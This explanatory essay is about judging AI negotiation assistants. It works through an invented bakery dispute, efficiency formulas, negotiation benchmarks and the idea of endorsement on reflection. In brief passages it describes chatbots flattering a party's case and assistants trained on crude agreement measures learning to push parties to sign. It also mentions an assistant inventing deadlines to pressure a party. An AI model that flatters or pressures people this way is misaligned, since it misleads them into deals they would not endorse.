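# Judging AI negotiation assistants by whether the parties would endorse the settlement

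## What AI negotiation assistants do, and a worked dispute

An AI negotiation assistant is an AI system that helps people reach an agreement. Some work between the parties to a dispute and suggest terms to both. Others advise one side in private, or bargain and close deals for a person who never sees the offers. Most use a language model to interview people about what they want, draft proposals and answer objections. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system needs a way to tell a good settlement from a bad one. The easiest measures are whether the parties signed and whether they were pleased, but a party who signed and was pleased might still reject the settlement a month later.

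### Mediators, advisers and delegates

An AI mediator serves all the parties to a dispute. Like a human mediator, it may propose terms but cannot impose them. The United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, defines mediation as help from a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution".

Adri is an AI mediator sold by the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reports that Adri questions each side separately by chat and writes a summary, which that side can correct before the other side reads it. Adri then drafts a settlement. Each side votes to accept or reject the draft and can add an explanation, but the other side sees only the vote. The parties can go through up to 15 proposals in seven days, and if they agree, the platform produces a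 settlement for electronic signature. The base price is $299, and the founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, considers the service best for two-party disputes involving less than $25,000.

The confidential exchanges imitate the caucus, a private meeting between a mediator and one party. Jackson explained in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that Adri looks for each side's underlying goals and where they overlap, but does no legal analysis and does not estimate how a case would fare in court. Many testers of an earlier, fully automated version wanted a human involved, and a human mediator can now watch a case and step in. Most AI tools for mediation do less than Adri. According to *AI Mediation*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, they mainly assist trained mediators.

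An AI adviser serves one party and leaves every decision to them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 people, distinguishes an "advisor", which recommends a move that the user can veto, from a "coach", which criticises a move that the user has drafted. Since the user decides either way, "adviser" can cover both. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a more specialised adviser, the Resolution Simulator. One party to a construction dispute submits its documents and receives a simulated decision showing how an arbitrator might rule.

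Clients often get AI advice informally, by putting their case to a tool themselves. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say this gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to settle. The lawyers are not disinterested, since they also complain that clients now second-guess them more often.

An AI delegate negotiates for one party and can commit that party to a deal. The clearest trial so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without going back to the employees for approval. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee's agent bought him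 the same model of snowboard he already owned. The interviews had taken less than ten minutes each and did not always draw out much detail. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The law is moving towards treating such deals as binding. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, issued a model law that states may adopt. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it, and an automated system's actions count as those of the person using it, even when the outcome was unexpected. An optional article gives the user some protection. It bars the other side from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this.

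### Interests, alternatives and gains

Much of the vocabulary for judging a deal comes from *Getting to Yes*, which Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project published in 1981. They argued that negotiators waste effort defending positions and should look at interests instead. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason for demanding it. One of their examples was the Sinai Peninsula, which Egypt and Israel both claimed in 1978. Egypt wanted sovereignty and Israel wanted security, and the peace treaty of 1979 could serve both. EDR Blog's *Interests, Positions, and Conflict, Oh My* quotes their definition of interests as "needs, desires, concerns, and fears", which includes things that can't be priced.

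A party also needs to know when to walk away. Its reservation value is the worst deal it should accept, which depends on what it could get without an agreement. Negotiators call the best of those outside options the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". To find it, Program on Negotiation's *Reservation Price* recommends listing the plausible alternatives, estimating the value of each and picking the best. When a negotiation covers several issues, the walk-away point may be a package of terms rather than a single price. According to Sebenius's *BATNAs in Negotiation*, both sides will accept a deal only if each prefers it to its BATNA. A sound AI forecast of the arbitrator's ruling improves a party's estimate of its alternative, but a chatbot that flatters the party's case inflates the estimate and can lead the party to refuse a deal better than what it would win in arbitration.

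Joint gain is the value that parties create when each gives way on what matters less to it. A glossary of negotiation terms from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a house seller who does not care about the curtains and a buyer who would love to have them. By including the curtains, the seller loses almost nothing and makes the deal worth more to the buyer. When no such gains remain, the terms are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could improve them for one party without making them worse for another.

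Equally efficient settlements can divide the gain differently. In 1984 the law professor James White made the related complaint that *Getting to Yes* says too little about bargaining in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Fisher answered that parties can treat even the division of a fixed sum as a problem they share. This disagreement comes up in almost any worked example, including the one below.

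### Ana and Ben close the bakery

Ana and Ben, an invented pair, are ending their partnership in a bakery. They have to divide the shop's lease, the bakery's name and the cash that one partner will pay to buy the other out. An AI assistant asks each of them to spread 100 points over these three items according to how much each item matters to them, and it treats the points as their stated interests. Each partner estimates that going to court, given its cost and risk, would be worth 35 points, so each has a reservation value of 35.

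| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | 50 | 20 |
| Cash | 30 | 50 |
| Name | 20 | 30 |
| Going to court instead | 35 | 35 |

If they split every issue evenly, each gets half the points they placed on it. Ana gets 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 and Ben gets 10 + 25 + 15 = 50, for a total of 100. Both do better than in court. This assumes that half a lease or half a name is worth half its points, which is generous.

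They can do better still by trading. If Ana takes the lease and Ben takes the cash and the name, Ana has 50 points and Ben has 80, for a total of 130. No division has a higher total, because each item goes to the partner who gave it more points. The deal is also Pareto-efficient, because Ana could gain only by taking some of the cash or the name, which would leave Ben worse off.

However, Ben gets the whole joint gain of 30 points, and Ana has the same score as under the even split. If Ana took the name as well as the lease, she would have 70 points and Ben 50, a total of 120. That deal is also efficient, but Ana gets the whole gain over the even split. A system that ranks deals by total points will choose the 130-point deal. Ranking them this way treats one of Ana's points as worth the same as one of Ben's, which nothing in the exercise establishes.

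Mediator.ai, a service that opened in April 2026, makes calculations of this general kind, according to its founder's description on the discussion site Hacker News. A language model interviews each party about its preferences and compares draft agreements. The service uses these comparisons to estimate how much each party would value a given draft, and automatically searches for one that everybody is likely to accept.

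### Two facts that the points miss

Ben mainly wants Ana to acknowledge him as the bakery's founder. This was not on the list of issues, so he could not assign points to it. Perhaps some of his 30 points for the name were a stand-in for it, but even if he owned the name, the regulars could go on believing that Ana had started the bakery. A sentence on the shop wall naming him as founder might do more for him, and Ana might give up very little by agreeing to it. That would be a joint gain that the scoring could not reveal.

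The other fact is that the 130-point deal requires Ana to pay Ben instalments of 3,000 a month from a shop that clears 2,500 a month. Unless trade improves or she has savings to draw on, she will be 500 short in the first month and 6,000 short after a year.

Neither fact changes the deal's score of 130 points. The deal is still efficient and still beats court for both partners on the numbers they gave. But a party may not endorse it on reflection, and a party may be unable to carry it out. An agreement that is valid and meets the stated demands but has either of these flaws is a hollow agreement.

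An assistant's role partly determines how likely it is to notice the problem. A mediator that asks Ben in private why he wants the name has a fair chance of hearing about the founding. An adviser with access to Ana's accounts could compare 3,000 with 2,500. Two delegates working only from the point sheets would have no reason to hesitate, and the optional article in UNCITRAL's model law would probably not help Ana afterwards, since her delegate would have done what she could have expected of it. Human mediators guard against such deals by asking whether the terms would work and what happens if they fail, a practice called reality testing.

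### Acceptance, satisfaction, endorsement and durability

Suppose Ana and Ben sign anyway. Their signatures show acceptance, which means saying yes to the terms when they are offered. That evening the platform surveys them, and both give high marks, Ben because he did well on points and Ana because the quarrel is over. The survey measures satisfaction, which is how pleased a party reports being with the terms or the process.

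Endorsement on reflection is a stricter standard. It requires that a party approve the terms after time to think, with the relevant facts and alternatives in view and without pressure. Two weeks later, Ana has been through her accounts, and Ben has noticed that the agreement does not mention who founded the bakery. Either might now reject terms they were glad to sign. Durability means that the parties carry out the terms and the dispute stays settled. On the figures above, trouble could begin with Ana's first payment.

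A settlement can have some of these four without the others, in most combinations. Ben might resent the deal but keep to it for years because court would cost him more, so the deal would last without his endorsing it. Ana might approve of affordable terms after long thought and then lose the shop to a fire.

A real case in the Program on Negotiation's guide shows how little the parties' satisfaction at signing can establish. The mediator Myer Sankary was handling a dispute over a broken lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree that it would bind them if they stayed deadlocked. They preferred to keep bargaining and settled at $270,000. They learned only after signing that ChatGPT's figure was $275,000, and both remained satisfied. This was a mild test, since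 the figure was only $5,000 from their deal. Their reaction doesn't show whether either side still approved a month later or whether the landlord got the money.

Legal validity is also separate from endorsement, because a settlement can be enforceable against someone who no longer endorses it. Under the Singapore convention, a court may decline to enforce a mediated settlement if, for example, a party lacked legal capacity, the settlement cannot legally be performed, or a serious breach of standards by the mediator led a party to sign, but regret is not a ground for refusal. The convention covers only international commercial settlements, so it would not apply to a local bakery's dispute.

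People judge settlements by different standards. One is how well the terms serve the parties' stated interests, which favours the 130-point deal. Another is whether the parties would endorse the terms on reflection, and the missing acknowledgement alone could make the deal fail that test. A third is whether the settlement lasts, which makes Ana's 500-a-month shortfall matter most. Others are whether the process was fair or the terms just. Even a deal both partners like could fail on these grounds if, for example, Ana agreed to it without knowing what the law would have given her.

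## Judging a settlement by the interests the parties state

One way to judge a settlement is to ask each party in advance what matters to them and how much, then work out how much of it the terms deliver. By that standard, the 130-point bakery deal is a good one because it has the highest total.

This approach accepts what people say they want. If Ben puts 50 points on the cash, an assistant that marks a deal down because it thinks he ought to care more about the lease has replaced his judgement with its own. The approach also needs only the parties' answers and some arithmetic, so an assistant can score thousands of drafts before anyone reads one. A court or company can compare two assistants by giving both the same disputes and point allocations and seeing which one gets the parties more points. Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute, because people can give high marks for a charming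 mediator as well as for a good settlement.

The best evidence for scoring settlements, though, comes from studies of people negotiating without AI. Negotiators often sign a deal when another available deal would have been better for both sides, and they usually don't notice.

### Gains that contented negotiators miss

Leigh Thompson, who studies negotiation at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, did much of this research. In two studies in *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), most people entered the negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many corrected this assumption as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who corrected it early earned more than those who did so late.

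Thompson and Hastie separated two mistakes. The fixed-sum error is to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which leaves nothing to trade. Ana and Ben would make this error if they split every issue evenly without asking who cared more about the lease. The incompatibility error is to assume a conflict over something both sides want. If both partners want to hand over the shop in June, but each thinks the other wants a different month, they may compromise on September. The two errors turned out to be unrelated, so correcting one may do nothing to correct the other.

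The incompatibility error isn't rare. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation in which Thompson gave pairs of negotiators eight issues to settle. Both sides had the same preference on two of the issues, yet 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of the two. Bazerman also gives the example of a company that wants more staff training because it needs flexible workers, and employees who want more training because it makes their jobs safer. The employees suspect that management will resist, so they ask for and receive less training than they want.

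*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) pooled 32 experiments and found lose-lose agreements throughout. In what the paper calls the lose-lose effect, negotiators misjudge the other side's interests and reach an agreement that fails to serve interests both sides share. People sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible, so better information would prevent many of these agreements but probably not all.

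How the parties feel may not reflect any of this. In her textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, Thompson (2000) writes that people are usually unaware that their outcomes are inefficient, and some are even proud of them. According to Bazerman, negotiators who settled on the outcome they both wanted often believed that they had beaten the other side on that issue. A survey at signing would record such pride as satisfaction with the deal.

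People also judge terms by who offers them. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which the psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked two groups about the same arms-reduction proposal. Of those who thought it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% believed it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. Of those who thought it came from President Reagan, 27% believed it favoured the Soviet Union. A score computed from points the parties gave beforehand does not depend on who proposes the terms.

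An outsider may be better placed to find the missed gains. In the first experiment of *They saw a negotiation*, observers with no stake in the negotiation detected compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. In the second, getting heavily involved made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. The observers were people, so the results apply to software only by analogy, but they favour a mediator over an adviser who has adopted the client's view of the dispute.

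### Scoring the bakery deals

To find waste, an assistant needs a number for each party and a way of combining the numbers. The usual number is a weighted utility. For each issue, take the points the party placed on it, multiply by the share of that issue the party receives (from 0 to 1), and add up the results:

*U = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃*

Here *w* stands for the points and *s* for the shares. If Ana takes the lease and a fifth of the cash, her utility is 50 × 1 + 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0 = 56.

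Negotiation analysts such as Howard Raiffa of Harvard plot each possible deal as a point on a chart, with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The Pareto-efficient deals form the outer edge of these points, called the efficient frontier. A deal's distance from the frontier measures waste. From the even split, where each partner has 50, Ben's utility could rise to 80 without reducing Ana's, or Ana's could rise to 70 without reducing Ben's.

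Two formulas then compare whole deals. Joint surplus adds up what the parties gain over their reservation values, which for Ana and Ben are 35 each:

*joint surplus = (U of Ana − 35) + (U of Ben − 35)*

The Nash product multiplies the same two gains. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, who showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions on a fair bargain single out the deal with the highest product:

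*Nash product = (U of Ana − 35) × (U of Ben − 35)*

| Deal | Ana | Ben | Joint surplus | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue split evenly | 50 | 50 | 30 | 225 |
| Ana: lease. Ben: cash and name | 50 | 80 | 60 | 675 |
| Ana: lease and a fifth of the cash. Ben: the rest | 56 | 70 | 56 | 735 |
| Ana: lease and name. Ben: cash | 70 | 50 | 50 | 525 |

The two formulas favour different deals. Joint surplus is highest for the 130-point deal. The product is higher for the deal that lets Ana keep a fifth of the cash, even though that deal destroys four points of value, because a lopsided division lowers the product. If the partners can divide only the cash, the product is highest when Ana keeps exactly a fifth.

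Another advantage of the Nash product over the sum is that it does not require one of Ana's points to be worth the same as one of Ben's. If her points counted double, the total for the 130-point deal would become 100 + 80 = 180, and the total for the deal that gives her both lease and name would become 140 + 50 = 190, so the ranking by total would flip. The Nash product would double for every deal, so its ranking would not change.

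In this dispute, the deal that maximises the product is also the more practical one, but only by luck. Cutting the buyout by a fifth lowers Ana's instalments to 2,400 a month, which the shop can just cover. Neither formula includes the shop's earnings, so with slightly different points, maximising the product could have raised the instalments back above what she can pay.

Using either formula also requires the assistant to know which deals are possible. If the partners could share the name, Ana could reach her 56 points by taking a 30% share of it instead of a fifth of the cash, and Ben would have 71 points rather than 70. The deal that looked efficient would then be slightly wasteful. An assistant that doesn't consider sharing the name, or putting up a plaque about the founder, will underestimate the frontier and report less waste than there is.

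Scoring also gives the parties a reason to distort their answers, so what they say they want depends partly on how they expect the assistant to use it. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that going to court would be worth 45 points to her instead of 35. The product-maximising share of the cash for her then rises from a fifth to more than a third, which reduces Ben's share. No formula removes this problem altogether. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private limits without giving them a reason to lie, leaving one of them worse off or needing an outside subsidy.

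### Improving a deal after the parties have agreed

Looking for a better deal after the parties have reached one can remedy missed gains and partly remedy guarded answers. Raiffa proposed this in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). As Bazerman explains it, the negotiators reach an agreement in the ordinary way, then hire a third party to search for terms that both would prefer. If either side vetoes the third party's suggestion, the original agreement stands. Neither side can end up with less than it has already secured, so both can safely be franker about what they care about.

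Suppose Ana and Ben have signed the even split, which replaces court as their fallback. The 130-point deal would leave Ana with the 50 points she already has, so she has no reason to accept it. The deal that gives her a fifth of the cash would take her to 56 points and Ben to 70, so both should accept it based on their stated interests.

A simpler version needs no third party. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss has the two sides pause before carrying out the agreement and ask each other whether they can improve it. Bazerman suggests returning to a contract after three months, when the first stage of the work is running. By then the parties know things about the deal that they could not have known when they signed.

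An AI mediator that has both sides' points could run this search with very little computation. The veto would also help test whether the points are accurate. If Ben turns down 70 points in favour of 50, either he has made a mistake or the points leave out something that matters to him. A good assistant would ask him which before drafting another proposal.

### AgenticPay: hidden preferences over several terms

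Researchers now apply these formulas to language models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 buying and selling tasks, and ran five models on it. The tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. Some have a single buyer and seller, and others have several buyers or sellers competing.

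A task begins with a public description of the product, including a photograph. The buyer's agent privately receives the highest price it may pay, and the seller's agent the lowest it may accept. Each also gets private weights on the other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of delivery. The agents then take turns for up to 20 rounds. Before each message, an agent writes a private guess at the other side's limit and strategy. Each message must contain a complete proposed contract, and the agents have a deal when both propose the same one. The deal is valid only if neither side loses by it.

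The weights are in money, so they are easy to add. In an invented example, a flat with a short lease is worth 1,200 a month to the tenant and costs the landlord 1,000 to provide. A long lease is worth 20 less to the tenant, who may want to move, and 100 more to the landlord, who worries about the flat standing empty. With a short lease and a rent of 1,100, each side gains 100. With a long lease and a rent of 1,060, the tenant gains 120 and the landlord 160. The longer lease raises the total gain from 200 to 280, which negotiating over rent alone could not do because rent only moves money from one side to the other.

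Since the program knows both sets of weights, it can calculate the largest joint surplus that any contract could give, here 280, and divide each side's gain by it. Call the resulting shares *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller. The quality of a deal is 4 × *b* × *s*, a version of the Nash product that reaches 1 when the agents create all the available value and split it equally. The overall score for a valid deal is

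*0.99^(t−1) × (10 + 80 × quality + 10)*

where *t* is the round in which the agents agreed. The first 10 points are a bonus for closing a deal and the last 10 a bonus for efficiency. The discount takes off about 1% for each further round. In the invented flat, the short lease at 1,100 would score about 61 if agreed at once, and the long lease at 1,060 about 98.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with an average of 42.3 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 35.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8, and two open-weight models scored 25.1 and 22.9. The agents had little trouble agreeing. They usually finished within seven rounds and ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, depending on the model. But their contracts left 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed.

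Deals that were both efficient and fair were rarer still. Liu and colleagues required the joint surplus to come within five percentage points of the maximum and the product *b* × *s* to be at least 0.20. For a fully efficient deal, the second condition rules out any split more unequal than about 72 to 28. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but most of those were too unequal to qualify. GPT-5.4 reached the frontier in only 14.5% of its deals but produced almost as many that met both conditions.

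A single score hides whether the agents treated one party badly or wasted some of the possible gains. If two agents create all the possible value and split it 90 to 10, the quality is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If they create only 60% of the value and split it evenly, the quality is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.36.

The formula also rewards agreement itself. A first-round deal in which neither side gains anything earns 20 points, whereas failing to agree loses a little under 3, even though the two outcomes are equally good by the parties' own stated interests. Liu and colleagues checked whether the bonuses drove their results. Gemini's lead did not depend on them, since it also came first on the plain sum, the plain product and the gain of the worse-off side.

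These models date from early 2026 or before, so 42.3 may not be the limit of what current systems can do. The agents were also told to keep their limits and weights confidential, so the test mainly concerns delegates. A mediator that both sides trust with their point values can look up what a long lease is worth to the landlord and do the arithmetic, rather than guess.

An experiment in which the agents had more information gives some support for this. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over the quantity and price of a supply contract. The prompts included the payoff formulas but did not tell the seller how strong the buyer's demand was. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the best possible joint surplus, before any cost of delay. The task differs from AgenticPay's in too many ways for a clean comparison,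 but models given the payoff formulas evidently can find most of the value.

Highly efficient negotiations still divided the surplus very differently. When OpenAI's models negotiated with each other, the buyer took 40% of the surplus on average, and when Alibaba's Qwen models did so, the buyer took 70%. A company that compared suppliers of delegates on joint surplus alone would not see this difference. The weakest models in the study also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. Preventing such contracts is the most basic use of a party's stated interests, and a few lines of code can do it by comparing the contract with the party's limit and blocking the signature.

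### TERMS-Bench: agreement rate and share of the gain

In AgenticPay a language model negotiates on each side, so a bad result might come from either one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this by replacing one side with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, an agent bargains over a single price against an opponent whose limit, urgency and temperament the researchers set in advance. Fixed rules decide what the opponent offers, when it accepts and when it walks away, and a language model only puts those decisions into words.

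Each of 13 agents played the same 1,800 episodes. A deal was possible in two-thirds of them, and in some of those the opponent was under extra time pressure. In the remaining third, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. Of the six types of opponent, some gave honest hints about their attitude, some gave none, and one played hardball.

Zhang and colleagues measure an agent's success by its surplus efficiency. If a seller will go as low as 80 and a buyer as high as 120, there are 40 to share, and a buyer's agent that closes at 90 has captured 30 of them, or 0.75. Averaging over all the episodes in which a deal was possible, and counting a failure to agree as zero, gives a figure that splits neatly in two:

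*surplus efficiency = agreement rate × surplus given agreement*

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus given agreement | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
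| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Every agent closed at least 95% of the possible deals, except GPT-4o-mini, a small older model that Zhang and colleagues included for reference. A buyer of such systems can therefore learn almost nothing from the agreement rate. ByteDance's Doubao agreed more often than any other agent but took barely half of the available gain. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5.5 clearly improved on GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than 4.6. When no sensible deal existed, only one of the 13 agents, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever agreed to one, in 0.17% of those episodes.

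Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents extra information to find out what was holding them back. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from a correctly calculated estimate of the opponent's likely limit and temperament. Given the true values, it closed the whole gap to their near-optimal reference strategy. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, so its problem was acting on what it knew. For capable models, then, an honest answer about the other side's limit helped far more than a good estimate, which again favours a mediator that hears from both parties in private.

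All the models tested captured less value when the opponent's messages contained real hints about its attitude than when they contained none. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly remarks led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them negotiate badly. An agent may therefore know its client's interests perfectly and still serve them worse because of the other side's tone.

Surplus efficiency is a sensible way to judge a delegate but a bad way to judge a settlement. When price is the only issue, any price between the two limits creates the same total value, so an agent can raise its score only by taking from the other side. The buyer's agent that closes at 90 scores 0.75 and leaves the seller 0.25. If a mediator pursued a high score for one party, the other party would have good reason to dismiss the mediator.

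Developers can also train systems on the measures they choose, so the choice can affect how the systems behave. Bergemann and colleagues' benchmark separately measures whether an agent respects its limit, how much surplus it takes and how often it closes a deal. When they trained two small models on example negotiations, the share of surplus the models took roughly doubled, but their deal rate fell. A second stage of training, which rewarded results against a fixed opponent, brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting. An assistant trained on a crude measure of agreement can be expected to learn to get the parties to sign, whether or not the deal is good for them.

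### Preferences that the researchers assign

All these benchmarks look more conclusive than they are because the researchers write the preferences themselves. If the program assigns a simulated landlord a value of 100 for a long lease, a long lease is worth exactly 100 to that landlord, and no one can be wrong about it. Much of the evidence on human negotiators has the same limitation. The pairs who missed their shared preferences in Thompson's simulation were playing roles whose preferences Thompson had set.

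When each side's preferences are fixed, complete and written in its agent's instructions, researchers can measure a settlement against them. This is how Liu and colleagues can report that agents left at least a third of the value unclaimed. Doing the same for a real divorce or lease would require knowing how each side would rank every alternative. Fixed preferences also let Zhang and colleagues test two models against the same opponent and trace a poor result to one of them. A bad score on such a test is strong evidence against a system, because an agent that can't find a good trade under these conditions is unlikely to find one for a client who is still making up their mind.

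A good score is weaker evidence, since most of an assistant's work with Ana and Ben comes before the scoring starts. The assistant has to ask the right questions, in words they understand, and turn the answers into points. After a ten-minute interview, one Anthropic employee ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. AgenticPay has no interview, so an agent could score 100 on it and still be very bad at interviewing people.

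Weighted utility also assumes that each issue's value is separate from the others, but Ana may want the name only if she also has the lease, in which case the two are worth more together than her 70 points suggest. Liu and colleagues tried some alternatives by rescoring the contracts their agents had already signed. The proprietary models still scored higher than the open ones, and all of them remained far from the maximum. But when each further improvement in a term counted for less than the one before, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook Gemini for first place on the Nash product. A company choosing between those two would want to know which assumption fits its customers, which the benchmark can't determine.

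Simulated parties' scores also leave out facts that aren't on the list. A simulated Ben would accept the 130-point deal and be right to, because he wants nothing beyond his points. A simulated Ana could promise instalments she can't afford and still keep her score of 50, because the test ends when she agrees, before any payment is due.

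## Judging a settlement by whether the parties would endorse it on reflection

A human Ben, unlike a simulated one, may want something that his points don't cover. An assistant's makers could therefore judge a settlement by whether each party would endorse it on reflection.

The case for this standard starts with what makes a settlement binding. A judge can impose a result on Ana and Ben, but a mediator can't, so a mediated settlement has to get its authority from the partners themselves. The argument runs:

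1. A settlement has authority over the parties because they choose it.
2. A choice made in ignorance, in haste or under pressure carries less authority.
3. So a settlement has full authority only if the parties' choice was free of those defects.
4. The right test of a settlement is therefore whether each party would approve the terms without those defects.

Premise 1 is incomplete. If Ana turns down another shop because she relies on the deal, Ben owes her something even if he chose badly. Premise 2 doesn't quite match the law, since courts routinely enforce settlements people signed when tired or half-informed. But an enforceable settlement can be a poor guide to what the parties wanted, which is all the premise has to establish.

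The step to the conclusion is the weakest. If Ben chose in ignorance, his choice was flawed, but it doesn't follow that the choice he would have made with better information has any authority over him. Someone could accept the first three steps and conclude only that Ben should get the facts and choose again, which is the better remedy when it is possible. The choice he would have made matters mainly when nobody can ask him again, or when an assistant has to decide which terms to propose to him.

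### What Ben would need

To endorse a settlement on reflection, a party needs information, alternatives, time and freedom from pressure. Ben needs any information that could change his mind. He needs to know that the shop clears 2,500 a month, that the deal requires Ana to pay him 3,000, and that the draft doesn't mention who founded the bakery, but he doesn't need last year's flour prices.

Ben's alternatives include other settlement terms as well as court. If Ana keeps a fifth of the cash, he scores 70 instead of 80, but the instalments fall to 2,400. If his points track the money he actually receives, the larger buyout is better for him only if he collects more than 80% of it. The shop's entire earnings would cover 83% of it, so a few bad months would make the smaller buyout better. Either buyout could also include the sentence on the wall naming him as founder, if someone suggested it.

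Ben needs time because at the end of a long evening he may mostly want to win, or to go home. There is no standard waiting period. One night might be enough to decide who gets the dough mixer, but to decide on the buyout he needs enough time to read the accounts and talk to someone he trusts.

Pressure is harder to define, because every negotiator is under some. Ben's poor prospects in court are a fact he can weigh without being coerced. If Ana threatens to tell the regulars that he stole from the till, she is coercing him. An assistant puts pressure on him if it invents a deadline or sends him the same proposal nine times. Overdue rent is a borderline case, because nobody is threatening him but he may rush to accept the first offer that includes cash.

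Whether Ben would endorse the 130-point deal under these conditions depends on how strict the test is. In a weak version, he endorses the deal if he would sign it again rather than go to court, and he probably would. In a strict version, he must also not prefer other terms that were readily available. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI, takes the strict view. It counts an outcome as less endorsed if the person would later prefer a readily available revision. The deal fails that test, because Ana would have given up little by agreeing to the sentence on the wall. The strict version is more useful for comparing assistants, since almost any deal that beats court passes the weak one. However, it should count only revisions that the other party would also accept, because otherwise Ben could withhold his endorsement until he got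 everything.

### Informed consent in mediation

Mediators already have a professional rule close to this one. In the United States, the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution publish the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which they revised in 2005. The first standard, self-determination, requires the parties to decide voluntarily and without coercion, making "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". The mediator Bruce Meyerson points out that the 1994 version referred to a "voluntary, uncoerced agreement" and did not mention information. He thinks people who sue mediators for malpractice may well rely on the newer wording.

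Between the two versions, the law professor Jacqueline Nolan-Haley argued in *Informed Consent in Mediation* (1999) that mediators should take informed consent more seriously. In her view, how much this requires of them depends on where the mediation takes place, how voluntary the parties' consent is and whether they have lawyers. She expected parties without lawyers to benefit most, and cheap AI mediation is likely to attract many of them. Adri, the $299 service, does no legal analysis, so a user without a lawyer could agree to its draft without learning what a court might have awarded.

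The Model Standards require less of a mediator than the endorsement test requires of a settlement. They acknowledge that a mediator "cannot personally ensure" that anyone's choice was free and informed. Where appropriate, the mediator should tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals, but no one has to check afterwards whether the parties still approve. The standards are stricter about the mediator's own motives. A mediator must not undermine self-determination to raise settlement rates, and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules bind only where a court or regulator has adopted them, and they were written for human mediators. Still, a company that trains an assistant to maximise signatures, or charges only when the parties settle, has the incentives that the rules are meant to keep away from human mediators.

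### Informed preferences in philosophy

Philosophers have developed the idea of an informed choice much further, usually to explain what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind, without anyone telling them what to value. Ben may want the bakery's name because he imagines that owning it would make the regulars think of him as the founder. If the desire faded when he pictured them still believing that Ana started the bakery, it would not be rational by Brandt's test.

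In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton distinguished what a fully informed person would want for himself from what he would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton takes this to indicate what is good for Lonnie. The two versions can need different things. A fully informed Ben has no use for an accountant because he knows what is in the books, but he would want the actual Ben to hire one. An assistant that follows Railton would therefore consider what the informed Ben would recommend to the actual Ben, given the actual Ben's limited knowledge.

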